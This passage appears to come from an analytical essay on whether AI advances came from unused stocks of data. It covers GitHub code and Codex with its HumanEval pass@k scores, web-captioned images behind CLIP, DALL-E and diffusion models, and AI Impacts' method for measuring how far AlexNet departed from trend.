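But someone had to gather the pages and throw out nearly 99% of them, and the best filters relied on judgements that Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors had already made. Nobody charged OpenAI for the text, but *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that copyright protects much of the web in most legal systems, and that the number of sites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. Common Crawl's archive includes millions of articles from paywalled newspapers and magazines, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

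A larger budget explains the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-3 much better than the overhang model does. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, at an estimated cost of several million dollars. If a fixed budget buys ten times more computing every five years, as in the worked example earlier, cheaper hardware would account for a factor of about 1.8 in the fifteen months between the two models, but the computing used in training grew by a factor of 250. Hardly any of the method was new, since GPT-3 uses GPT-2's design with a small change to its attention. The overhang model fits the years from 2017 to 2019 better, when the transformer first made it practical to learn from so much text.

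Still, AI training had reached this scale before 2020. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* reports that DeepMind passed 10²³ FLOP with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. GPT-3 took about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero. At least one company could therefore have paid to train something close to GPT-3 three years earlier, had it believed that a bigger language model was worth the money.

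### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for possible repeated training on the same text. GPT-3 processed a thousandth of that. By January 2026, language models typically trained on between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so a model at the top of this range would use about 7% of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. They had first forecast, in 2022, that high-quality text would run out by 2026. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* attributes the change in forecast partly to techniques that make better use of the same data.

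The share depends heavily on what counts as usable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) puts Common Crawl's text from before 2023 at 240 trillion tokens. If only 1.3% of it were kept, as in GPT-3's filter, about 3 trillion would remain, and the largest models have already processed several times that amount. But much of the rejected text may be useful. The paper compares models trained on a random sample of 670 million tokens with models trained on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text, provided they trained for long enough. These experiments were small, but they suggest that filtering is partly a way to save computing power, in which case the usable stock of text grows as computing gets cheaper.

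## Code-writing models in 2021: public software repositories

In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a language model that could write short computer programs from a description in English. Codex had the same design as GPT-3 and was less than a tenth of its size, but OpenAI had also trained it on public code from the website GitHub. Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, used a related version of Codex.

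### Code written for other programmers

Programmers use GitHub to store and collaborate on projects. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and a history of every change. GitHub's *Thank you for 100 million repositories* (2018) reports about 33,000 repositories in 2008 and 100 million in November 2018, nearly a third of them less than a year old. On average, the number more than doubled each year.

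Public repositories contain a lot of useful information besides the code. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) lists records of who wrote what, how bugs were fixed and what reviewers said. Programmers explain their code in comments, which gives a model millions of examples of English descriptions next to matching programs. Many projects also include tests, small programs that check whether the rest of the code gives the right results.

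### What researchers did with it before 2021

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, trained simple language models on ten Java projects and a large collection of C programs. These were *n-gram* models, which count how often each token follows the previous two or three. They found that code was much more predictable than English, because programmers repeat themselves a lot. They used this predictability to build a tool that improved the suggestions in Eclipse, a popular Java editor.

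A year later, Allamanis and Sutton tried the same method on about a hundred times as much code, 352 million lines from 14,807 GitHub projects (*Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, 2013). The model's average uncertainty about the next token was 4.9 bits, compared with 6 bits in the earlier work, which is equivalent to choosing among about 30 equally likely tokens instead of 64.

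The researchers then replaced every name and fixed value in the code with a placeholder, leaving only the structure to predict. On this version, the model stopped improving after about 100,000 lines, less than a two-thousandth of the training set. When names and values were left in, everything the model gained from the rest of the code came from learning them. This is unusually direct evidence of an idle stock, because the researchers had the code and the computing power to process it, but their method got little out of it.

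Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, collected 6 million functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from GitHub, 2 million of them with documentation. They wanted to improve code search rather than generate code. The simplest of their neural networks did better on realistic search queries than the more elaborate ones.

By then, programmers were starting to apply GPT-2's design to code. The Next Web's *This AI powered autocompleter tool can speed up your coding* describes Deep TabNine, a completion tool based on GPT-2 and trained on over 2 million GitHub files. *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft tool that could complete a whole line of code. Microsoft trained its model, a variant of GPT-2, from scratch on 1.2 billion lines from 52,000 popular projects, using 80 GPUs. Programmers were therefore using transformers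 trained on GitHub code, the basic combination behind Codex, at least a year before Codex, though for a more modest purpose.

### How OpenAI made Codex

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, explain that GPT-3 could already write simple programs in the language Python, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In May 2020, the month GPT-3 came out, OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public repositories. After removing duplicates and files over a megabyte, it had 179 gigabytes. A filter then removed files that

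- a program had probably generated
- had lines averaging more than 100 characters, or any line over 1,000
- contained few letters and digits.

This left 159 gigabytes. Lines averaged at most 100 characters, so that is at least 1.5 billion lines, compared with 240 million lines of Python in Microsoft's collection.

OpenAI took versions of GPT-3 with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them on 100 billion tokens of this code. GPT-3's tokens suited English but represented Python's indentation inefficiently, so the team added tokens for runs of spaces, and the code then needed about 30% fewer tokens. At three or four bytes per token, the models would have gone through the collection about twice. OpenAI had left more than half of its filtered web text unused when it trained GPT-3, whereas Codex used a large share of all the public Python on GitHub. OpenAI trained Codex on finished files and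 did not use the edit histories or reviews.

The code training was cheap by GPT-3's standards. At six operations per parameter and token, the largest Codex needed

6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁹ = 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 2% of GPT-3's training compute. Chen and colleagues put it higher, at roughly what the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 had needed for its original training. That would be about 7%.

### HumanEval and pass@k

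Earlier researchers had often scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, sometimes with BLEU, a measure used for translation. But a program can resemble a working one and still fail, so OpenAI wrote a new test, HumanEval, of 164 small programming problems. The model gets a function's name, its inputs and an English description, and has to write the rest. An answer counts only if it passes all of the problem's checks, which average 7.7 per problem. OpenAI had the problems written by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones.

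The score is called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two of them work. Its pass@1 is 2/5, or 40%. For pass@2, there are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts, and in three of them both attempts are failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. In general, with *n* attempts of which *c* are correct,

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

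where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The final score is the average over all problems. If the model failed a second problem five times out of five, its pass@2 for the two problems together would be 35%. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem.

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, smaller version | 12 billion | 0% | near 0% |
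| Tabnine, largest free version | not given | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The pass@100 scores overstate how well the models would do in practice, because someone has to run the checks to find out which of the hundred attempts works. When OpenAI instead picked the attempt that Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, it solved the problem 44.5% of the time.

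### What the code was worth

The smallest Codex model solved more problems than a GPT-3 model a thousand times its size, so training on code clearly mattered a great deal. GPT-J, an open model from outside OpenAI, is an intermediate case. It learned from the Pile, which, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), mixes ordinary text with programming forums, software documentation and popular GitHub repositories. GitHub code made up 8% of the Pile. That was enough for GPT-J to solve one problem in nine, but a Codex model with a twentieth of the parameters did slightly better.

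Pass@1 also rose steadily with model size, from 2.0% for the smallest Codex model to 28.8% for the largest, even though all of them learned from the same code. The larger models gained far more from that code, as we'd expect if the advance depended on compute.

Codex-S shows that the tests in the repositories were also valuable. OpenAI ran projects' own tests and recorded each function's inputs and outputs, which gave it about 40,000 new practice problems with checks for testing solutions. It added 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-preparation sites, and dropped any problem that Codex failed to solve in 100 attempts. Training on correct solutions to the remaining problems raised the largest model's score by nine points.

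Codex was trained on all this code, but Chen and colleagues still expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of the problems than it did. When they chained simple instructions ("convert to lowercase", then "remove every third character"), each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two or three.

### Whether Codex needed GPT-3

OpenAI started from GPT-3 because it expected a model already trained on English text to handle the descriptions better. To the team's surprise, models trained from scratch on code did just as well in the end, although models that started from GPT-3 learned faster. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been enough code to make up for the lack of earlier text training.

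Another OpenAI paper from the same year supports this explanation. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python alone and others on English text first, then worked out how much extra Python the text was worth. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* characters of Python, they found

extra Python ≈ 19,000 × *D*^0.18 × *N*^0.38

By Hernandez and colleagues' formula, training a 12-billion-parameter model on English text before 300 million characters of Python has the same effect as adding 4.3 billion characters of Python, 14 times the original amount. With Codex's 159 billion characters, it is equivalent to adding about 13 billion, an increase of only 8%. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the formula was fitted to cases where code was scarce, but it is consistent with OpenAI's result. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments,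 very small models with plenty of code even did worse if they had been trained on English first.

Codex depended on the type of model GPT-3 was and on OpenAI's experience of training it, but GPT-3's trained parameters were convenient but replaceable. If GitHub had held only a thousandth as much Python, the text GPT-3 was trained on would probably have been essential.

### How well Codex fits the overhang model

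Codex supports the overhang model better than GPT-3 does, because programmers had written the code for their own purposes, the older method had stopped learning its structure after 100,000 lines, and OpenAI didn't need a record budget. Code training for the 300-million-parameter Codex took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a third of what Google had used for BERT-Large in 2018. Adding 300 billion tokens of text training would still leave the total below GPT-2's. Two or three years earlier, someone could probably have afforded to train a model that solved a tenth of these problems.

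However, developers began using the stock of public code soon after a suitable method existed. Deep TabNine appeared in the same year as GPT-2, and OpenAI began collecting code in the month it published GPT-3. Most of the year between GPT-3 and Codex looks like ordinary development time. The amount of public code was also growing so fast that an earlier Codex would have had much less to learn from. HumanEval was new, so there is no earlier series of scores to show how far Codex departed from the trend. The closest baseline is Tabnine's 2.6%, which comes from one free product.

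### The "coding overhang" of December 2025

In December 2025 some programmers began to talk about a different kind of overhang. By then language models could work as coding agents, which edit files, run programs and fix their own mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he could be "10X more powerful" if he properly combined the tools of the past year, and that failing to do so felt like a lack of skill. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* concluded that even the best programmers were trying to catch up with roughly tenfold improvements that depended only on how they used the tools.

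This overhang is unused model ability, not unused data, so collecting more code would not reduce it. One reader of the post got noticeably better programs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by asking it to review its own work. The reader thought companies' established ways of working were an even bigger obstacle.

But the tenfold figure is one person's impression, and better models are a simpler explanation for it. In an interview published that October, Karpathy said that the models were "not there". Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November, and the post suggests that this may have been the big change for many people. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, wrote in January that small improvements in the November models had moved them across an "invisible capability line". By February Karpathy seemed to agree. In a passage that Willison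 reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and credited the change to better models.

People who hadn't practised can help separate the two explanations, because they should have noticed little change if skill was the bottleneck. Willison quotes Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres and had tried AI coding tools now and then for two years. He thought the results were garbage every time. Around January 2026 he tried again and built a useful lighting application in a few days. This is only one anecdote, but it favours the explanation that the models improved.

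Other accounts allow that the models had some unused ability. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* notes that Claude Code seemed to improve weeks after it began using Opus 4.5, and suggests that a small change to the product may have been the cause. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits the combination of the new model and Claude Code, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try it. The models could probably do more than people were using them for, but in these accounts that gap had existed for only a few weeks.

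It is also hard to separate the effects of users' skill from those of better models, because each new model changes which skills are useful. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that he had to readjust every month or two, and that new colleagues sometimes used the latest model best because they had no memory of what older ones couldn't do. He has an interest in praising the product, but if he's right, the "coding overhang" is mostly users' delay in adapting to fast progress. GitHub's code, by contrast, had accumulated for years before any model could learn much from it.

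## Text-to-image models in 2021 and 2022: captioned images from the web

In January 2021 OpenAI announced two models trained on captioned images from the web. CLIP measures how well a text fits an image, and DALL-E generates an image from a description. By May 2022 OpenAI had two newer image generators and Google had one, and all three produced much more realistic images than DALL-E. ImageNet's labels had taken years of paid work, but most of the web captions already existed because people who ran websites had written them for visitors and search engines.

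### Text written for screen readers and search engines

A web page's code can include *alternative text* (alt-text) for each image, a short description that browsers show if the image doesn't load. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues explain in *LAION-5B* (2022) that screen-reading software may read it to visually impaired people, and that search engines can use it to index pages without analysing the images. Common Crawl had been archiving this text, along with the images' addresses, since 2008. LAION, a group that builds open datasets, went through the archive and collected about 50 billion images with alt-text.

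Most researchers had worked with far smaller collections:

| Dataset | Where the text came from | Image-text pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MS-COCO (2014) | People hired to describe photographs | 330,000 |
| Visual Genome (2017) | People hired to describe parts of photographs | 5.4 million |
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | Alt-text, heavily cleaned | 3.3 million |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | Alt-text, with looser filters | 12 million |
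| DALL-E's training set (2021) | Various websites | 250 million |
| CLIP's training set (2021) | Various websites | 400 million |
| ALIGN's training set (2021) | Alt-text, lightly filtered | 1.8 billion |
| LAION-400M (2021) | Alt-text, filtered with CLIP | 413 million |
| LAION-5B (2022) | Alt-text, filtered with CLIP | 5.85 billion (2.32 billion in English) |

A collection of 100 million Flickr photos, YFCC100M, was also available, but many of its "titles" were camera-generated file names. In the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that only 15 million of the photos had a title or description in ordinary English, which is about the size of ImageNet.

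Learning from captions was an old idea. In 1999 one group trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents from the images next to them. In 2016 another group trained AlexNet to predict words from the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photos, and what it learned was about as useful for other tasks as what it learned from ImageNet's labels. A 2017 system called Visual N-Grams could sort photos into ImageNet's categories without training on its labels, but it was right only 11.5% of the time, while older methods that used labels reached 50%. Radford and colleagues thought that poor scores like this explained why so few researchers used captions. The attempts just before CLIP were also small, using days of chip time and 100,000 to 200,000 images, while other vision models used years of chip time and up to billions of images.

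### How CLIP learned

OpenAI compiled 500,000 search terms, mostly words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. This produced 400 million pairs, an average of 800 per term.

The team first trained a network to write each image's caption word by word. This was slow, probably because so many different captions could go with the same picture. A simpler network that predicted which words the caption contained, in any order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Switching to *contrastive* training, in which the network only has to work out which caption belongs to which image, made learning another four times faster. It works like this:

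1. The training program takes a batch of 32,768 images with their captions.
2. One network converts each image into a vector, and a second network converts each caption into a vector of the same length.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The batch gives over a billion similarities, but only 32,768 of them are for true pairs.
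4. It converts the similarities into probabilities and adjusts both networks to make the true pairs more probable.

The program converts the similarities to probabilities with the same formula that attention uses for its weights, but first divides each similarity by a number *τ*. A smaller *τ* makes the probabilities differ more. Suppose a batch has only three captions, with similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a photo of a dog. At OpenAI's starting value of *τ* = 0.07, their probabilities are 77%, 18% and 4%. If the first caption is the right one, training moves its vector closer to the photo's and moves the other two away. The program also does the same for each caption across all the images.

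The trained model can sort photos into categories it has no labelled examples of. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the photo's. CLIP got 76.2% of ImageNet's photos right this way, matching a standard 2015 network trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples. It was much worse at counting objects and at recognising German traffic signs, which DanNet had recognised more accurately than people did in 2011.

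Radford and colleagues warn against crediting the whole rise from 11.5% to 76.2% to contrastive training. CLIP used ten times as much data as Visual N-Grams and probably more than a thousand times as much training compute. When they trained a smaller CLIP on the same Flickr photos as Visual N-Grams, it matched the older system's score within a single GPU-day. This suggests that contrastive training greatly reduced the compute needed to learn from captions, but the best CLIP model still took 12 days on 256 GPUs, or about 3,070 GPU-days. That is twice as many as AlphaGo's three training runs took, and CLIP's chips were newer.

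### How CLIP selected the next dataset

OpenAI published CLIP but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most people who have since tried to reproduce or extend CLIP have used open datasets, most commonly LAION's.

LAION used CLIP to build its datasets of captioned images. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how LAION searched Common Crawl's files for images with alt-text, downloaded the images, and dropped any pair whose text was shorter than five characters or whose image was smaller than 5 kilobytes. CLIP then calculated the similarity between each image and its text, and LAION kept only pairs that scored at least 0.3, a threshold it chose after inspecting examples. For LAION-5B it lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for all other text. Filtering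 at these thresholds removed around 90% of the 50 billion images.

The downloading needed little equipment. LAION rented small cloud computers with two virtual processors and 1 gigabyte of memory, each of which could handle 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 300 of them would get through 50 billion links in four to six months. Choosing among the images would have been far harder without CLIP, because nobody could have checked them all by hand. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that open versions of CLIP trained on LAION's data are not fully independent of the original, because the original was used to filter that data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same filtering step in DataComp, a later collection.

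CLIP was convenient for filtering image-text pairs but not essential. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes ALIGN, a similar Google model trained on 1.8 billion images with alt-texts, filtered only by simple rules. These rules removed texts that more than ten images shared, such as "1920x1080", texts with very rare words, and texts that were too short or too long. Captions like "file london barge race 2 jpg" stayed in the dataset. ALIGN still scored 76.4% on ImageNet, as good as CLIP, so a large enough number of pairs seems to make up for poor captions. But ALIGN used over four times as many pairs as CLIP and trained on 1,024 of Google's TPU cores. LAION's filter was probably more useful to groups that didn't have enough compute to train on so much noisy data.

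### DALL-E: predicting an image token by token

Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) observed in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* that researchers had mostly developed text-to-image models on small datasets such as MS-COCO, and asked whether the size of the datasets and models was limiting progress. To test this, they trained DALL-E, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, on 250 million pairs of images and captions, much as GPT-3 was trained on text.

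A transformer predicts tokens, but a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, too many to predict one by one. So OpenAI first trained a separate network to compress each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and to turn the grid back into a picture. This made the sequence 192 times shorter but lost some fine detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop front.

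The transformer then learned to predict the 1,024 image tokens in order, starting from a caption of up to 256 text tokens. It draws new pictures the same way. In most of its tests, OpenAI had DALL-E draw 512 pictures per caption and used CLIP to choose the best match. DALL-E could combine ideas that rarely occur together, such as a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, though it sometimes put the sweater on both animals.

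### Diffusion models: removing noise

A *diffusion model* learns to clean up noisy pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, often for a hundred steps or more. Researchers proposed the idea in 2015 and by 2020 had made it work well for pictures without captions.

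Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, applied it to captions. They relied on *guidance*, which exaggerates the caption's influence. The network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the caption (*c*) and once with an empty one (∅), and the program combines the predictions:

guided prediction = *ε*(∅) + *s* × (*ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅))

If the network predicts 0.3 for a pixel without the caption and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale *s* of 3 gives 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.9. Guidance makes pictures more realistic and closer to the caption, but also more alike. In GLIDE's ratings, guided pictures scored 171 Elo points higher than unguided ones for realism and 217 higher for matching the caption, which correspond to winning about 73% and 78% of comparisons.

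GLIDE used the same training data as DALL-E and roughly the same training compute, with less than a third of the parameters. Raters found its pictures more realistic than DALL-E's 87% of the time and better matched to the caption 69% of the time, even though OpenAI used CLIP to pick the best of many DALL-E pictures and generated only one GLIDE picture per caption. Some of the lead came from the blurriness of DALL-E's pictures. When OpenAI passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's compression network, the rates fell to 66% and 61%. The rest of the lead must come from the method, since the data and compute were about equal.

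OpenAI's next system, DALL-E 2, combined CLIP with diffusion. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes one model that predicts a CLIP image vector from the caption and another that generates an image from that vector. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), DALL-E 2's CLIP model was trained on about 650 million image-caption pairs.

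Google's Imagen used part of T5, a language model trained on text from Common Crawl and on no images, to encode captions. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the diffusion model. Google also trained Imagen on about 860 million captioned images, nearly half of them from LAION-400M. Imagen therefore benefited from both Common Crawl's text and the captioned images.

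### Latent diffusion

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of compute. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues note that training the best ones often took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and that making 50,000 pictures took about five days on one fast GPU. Most of the information in a digital picture describes detail that people can't see, but a pixel-based model has to process all of it at every step.

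To fix this, they compressed the picture first, as DALL-E does, and ran the diffusion on the compressed version. Shrinking the height and width eightfold turns 65,536 pixels into 1,024 positions. A decoder restores the full picture once, at the end. The compression network needs training only once and can then serve many diffusion models.

The saving was large, though proportionally smaller than the drop in positions. In a test of filling in missing parts of pictures, fourfold compression in each direction cut the time for one pass through the data from 20.7 hours to between 6.7 and 7.7, and gave better results after six passes. But models that shrank pictures 32-fold in each direction soon stopped improving, because the compression had removed too much information.

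Rombach and colleagues trained a text-to-image model on LAION-400M. Its successor, Stable Diffusion, was trained on images with English captions from LAION-5B, including a subset that LAION had selected for attractiveness using a program based on CLIP. Both models used latent diffusion, which made training affordable for a group outside the largest companies. Stable Diffusion's developers released the model to the public.

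### Image quality, and what FID misses

The standard measure of quality is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception converts every real and generated picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the statistics of the two sets. If there were only one number per picture, with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, the formula would be

FID = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

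Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better and identical sets score zero. If each picture were described by a single number, two sets with means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would have an FID of 2. The actual calculation uses many numbers per picture and their correlations. For MS-COCO, researchers usually generate pictures from 30,000 of its captions and compare them with its photographs.

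| System | Trained on MS-COCO? | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttnGAN (2017) | Yes | 35.49 |
| DM-GAN (2019) | Yes | 32.64 |
| DF-GAN (2020) | Yes | 21.42 |
| XMC-GAN (2021) | Yes | 9.33 |
| DALL-E (2021) | No | 17.89 or about 28 |
| Latent diffusion, before Stable Diffusion (2021) | No | 12.63 |
| GLIDE (2021) | No | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | No | 10.39 |
| Imagen (2022) | No | 7.27 |

The first four systems are *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network generates pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated. OpenAI's later papers report an FID of about 28 for DALL-E, but Saharia and colleagues report 17.89. Different settings may explain the gap, since DALL-E's score improves when CLIP selects from more pictures.

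Models trained on web captions could draw a far wider range of subjects than those trained on MS-COCO, but FID scores on MS-COCO's captions mostly don't measure this, and they show no breakthrough in 2021. XMC-GAN, trained on MS-COCO's few hundred thousand pairs, had a better FID than DALL-E, GLIDE or even DALL-E 2. Training on MS-COCO is a big advantage in this test. LAFITE, another system from 2021, scored 8.12 with that training and 26.94 without it (lower is better).

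FID rankings also differ from people's judgments. Raters found DALL-E's pictures more realistic than DF-GAN's 90% of the time, although DALL-E's FID is worse by OpenAI's later figure. Slightly blurring all the pictures, including the real ones, put DALL-E ahead of its competitors by about six points, so its lack of fine detail had been worsening its score. DALL-E 2 had a better FID than GLIDE, but raters found their pictures about equally realistic and thought GLIDE's matched the captions better. DALL-E 2's pictures were more varied, which improves FID.

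FID also doesn't measure whether a picture fits its caption, because it compares whole sets of pictures. Saharia and colleagues tried CLIP in place of T5 as Imagen's text encoder and got similar scores on MS-COCO. But on their own test of 200 harder captions, which covered skills such as counting and combining unusual objects, raters preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories. Even Imagen's pictures were still less convincing than photographs. When raters picked the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real one, they chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, or 44% when there were no people in the scene.

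### An idle stock and several new methods

The captioned images were clearly a large stock of data that had gone mostly unused. LAION-5B contains about 190 times as many English image-text pairs as Conceptual 12M, and the web pages behind it had existed for years. Website owners had written the text for their own purposes, and the earlier systems had learned little from it.

It is harder to say that the data caused the advance. Contrastive training, image tokens and guided diffusion all became practical ways of using image-caption pairs within two years, so no single method made the accumulated data useful. GLIDE outperformed DALL-E without using more data. Guidance alone improved the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63. Progress also didn't slow after DALL-E, as we would expect if DALL-E had used up a surplus of data. Imagen achieved a far better score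 sixteen months later, though it had over three times as many pairs, which may account for part of the improvement.

Diffusion may not have been essential either. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) reports an FID of 7.23 for Parti, a 2022 Google model that predicts image tokens in broadly the same way as DALL-E. This suggests that DALL-E's approach could still be improved a lot. The overhang model best fits the years before 2021, when billions of captions went almost unused. From then on, better methods and larger training runs seem to explain more of the progress than the captions.

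### LAION-5B after its release

LAION published links to pictures and their captions, not the pictures, so its datasets shrink as websites take pictures down. LAION recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and warned against building products on it without careful checks. By then, an audit of LAION-400M had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. These findings were one of Google's reasons for not releasing Imagen.

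In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, a new version without the links known to lead to such material. LAION has since used Common Crawl again, this time to find videos. In *LAION Big Video Dataset*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues describe a collection of 1.3 billion video links, from which they downloaded 10 million hours of footage. They had to generate captions for the clips with AI.

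## How far each jump departed from the earlier trend

AlexNet and AlphaGo both surprised experts. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, Yann LeCun wrote that AlexNet's result had stunned the whole field of computer vision. But surprise is a poor measure of a jump, because people may not have been watching the trend. AI Impacts instead measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level.

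### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with the trend up to the previous one. The researchers first decide which earlier years belong to the trend and whether progress in them looks linear or exponential. They then take the average yearly progress between the first and last of those records, without fitting a line through the points in between, and calculate

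discontinuity = (new record − last record) / (average progress per year) − (years since last record)

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It also calls one "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out from it.

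The formula subtracts the years that passed, so catching up after a stall doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a score rises by two points a year, stalls for ten years and then gains 20 points at once, the discontinuity is 20/2 − 10 = 0. But an overhang can produce this pattern. If the researchers instead treat the ten flat years as the trend, the average progress is zero and the discontinuity is infinite.

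### AlexNet

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this method to the ImageNet contest. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. For AlexNet, AI Impacts uses 16.4%, the result without extra training images.

The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, and AlexNet's was 9.4 points lower than the 2011 winner's. That is 3.9 years' worth of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 2.9 years beyond the one expected. But error rates probably don't fall in a straight line, since going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore also tried the logarithm of the error rate and the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs per mistake.

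| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to AlexNet | Discontinuity (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (halvings of the error rate) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal (photographs per mistake) | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

All three figures are below ten years, so AlexNet was not a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Using the winning entry's error rate of 15.3% raises them only to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years.

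These results depend heavily on a single year of progress. A straight line, an exponential or almost any other curve fits two points equally well, and a chance result in either year would change the slope. The contests may also have differed in difficulty. A single AlexNet network got 17.0% of the 2010 contest's photographs wrong and 18.2% of the 2012 contest's, a 1.2-point difference, which is half the 2.4-point trend.

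The 2012 runner-up, which used conventional methods, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. AI Impacts leaves it out because it wasn't a record, but it is the best evidence of where the field would have been without AlexNet. If we use it as the end of the old trend, conventional methods improved by one percentage point a year from 2010 to 2012. AlexNet's lead then equals 9.8 years of progress at that rate on raw error, 12.7 on the logarithm and 16.9 on the reciprocal, which makes it a substantial discontinuity on the last two scales.

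The raw scale also made the ten-year threshold impossible to reach in 2012. At 2.4 points a year, even a perfect program would have been only 9.75 years ahead of trend.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) notes that the PASCAL VOC contest had been running since 2005. Grace's charts of the contest show slow progress in 2011 at locating objects, which supports the impression that conventional methods were stalling. This longer series might have settled how far AlexNet departed from the earlier trend if AlexNet had a score there to compare with those methods.

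The error rate of a single network fell from AlexNet's 18.2% to 4.5% in 2015, halving about every year and a half. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, each halving would have taken nearly eight years. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump. If it had only used up a surplus of compute and data, progress should have slowed afterwards.

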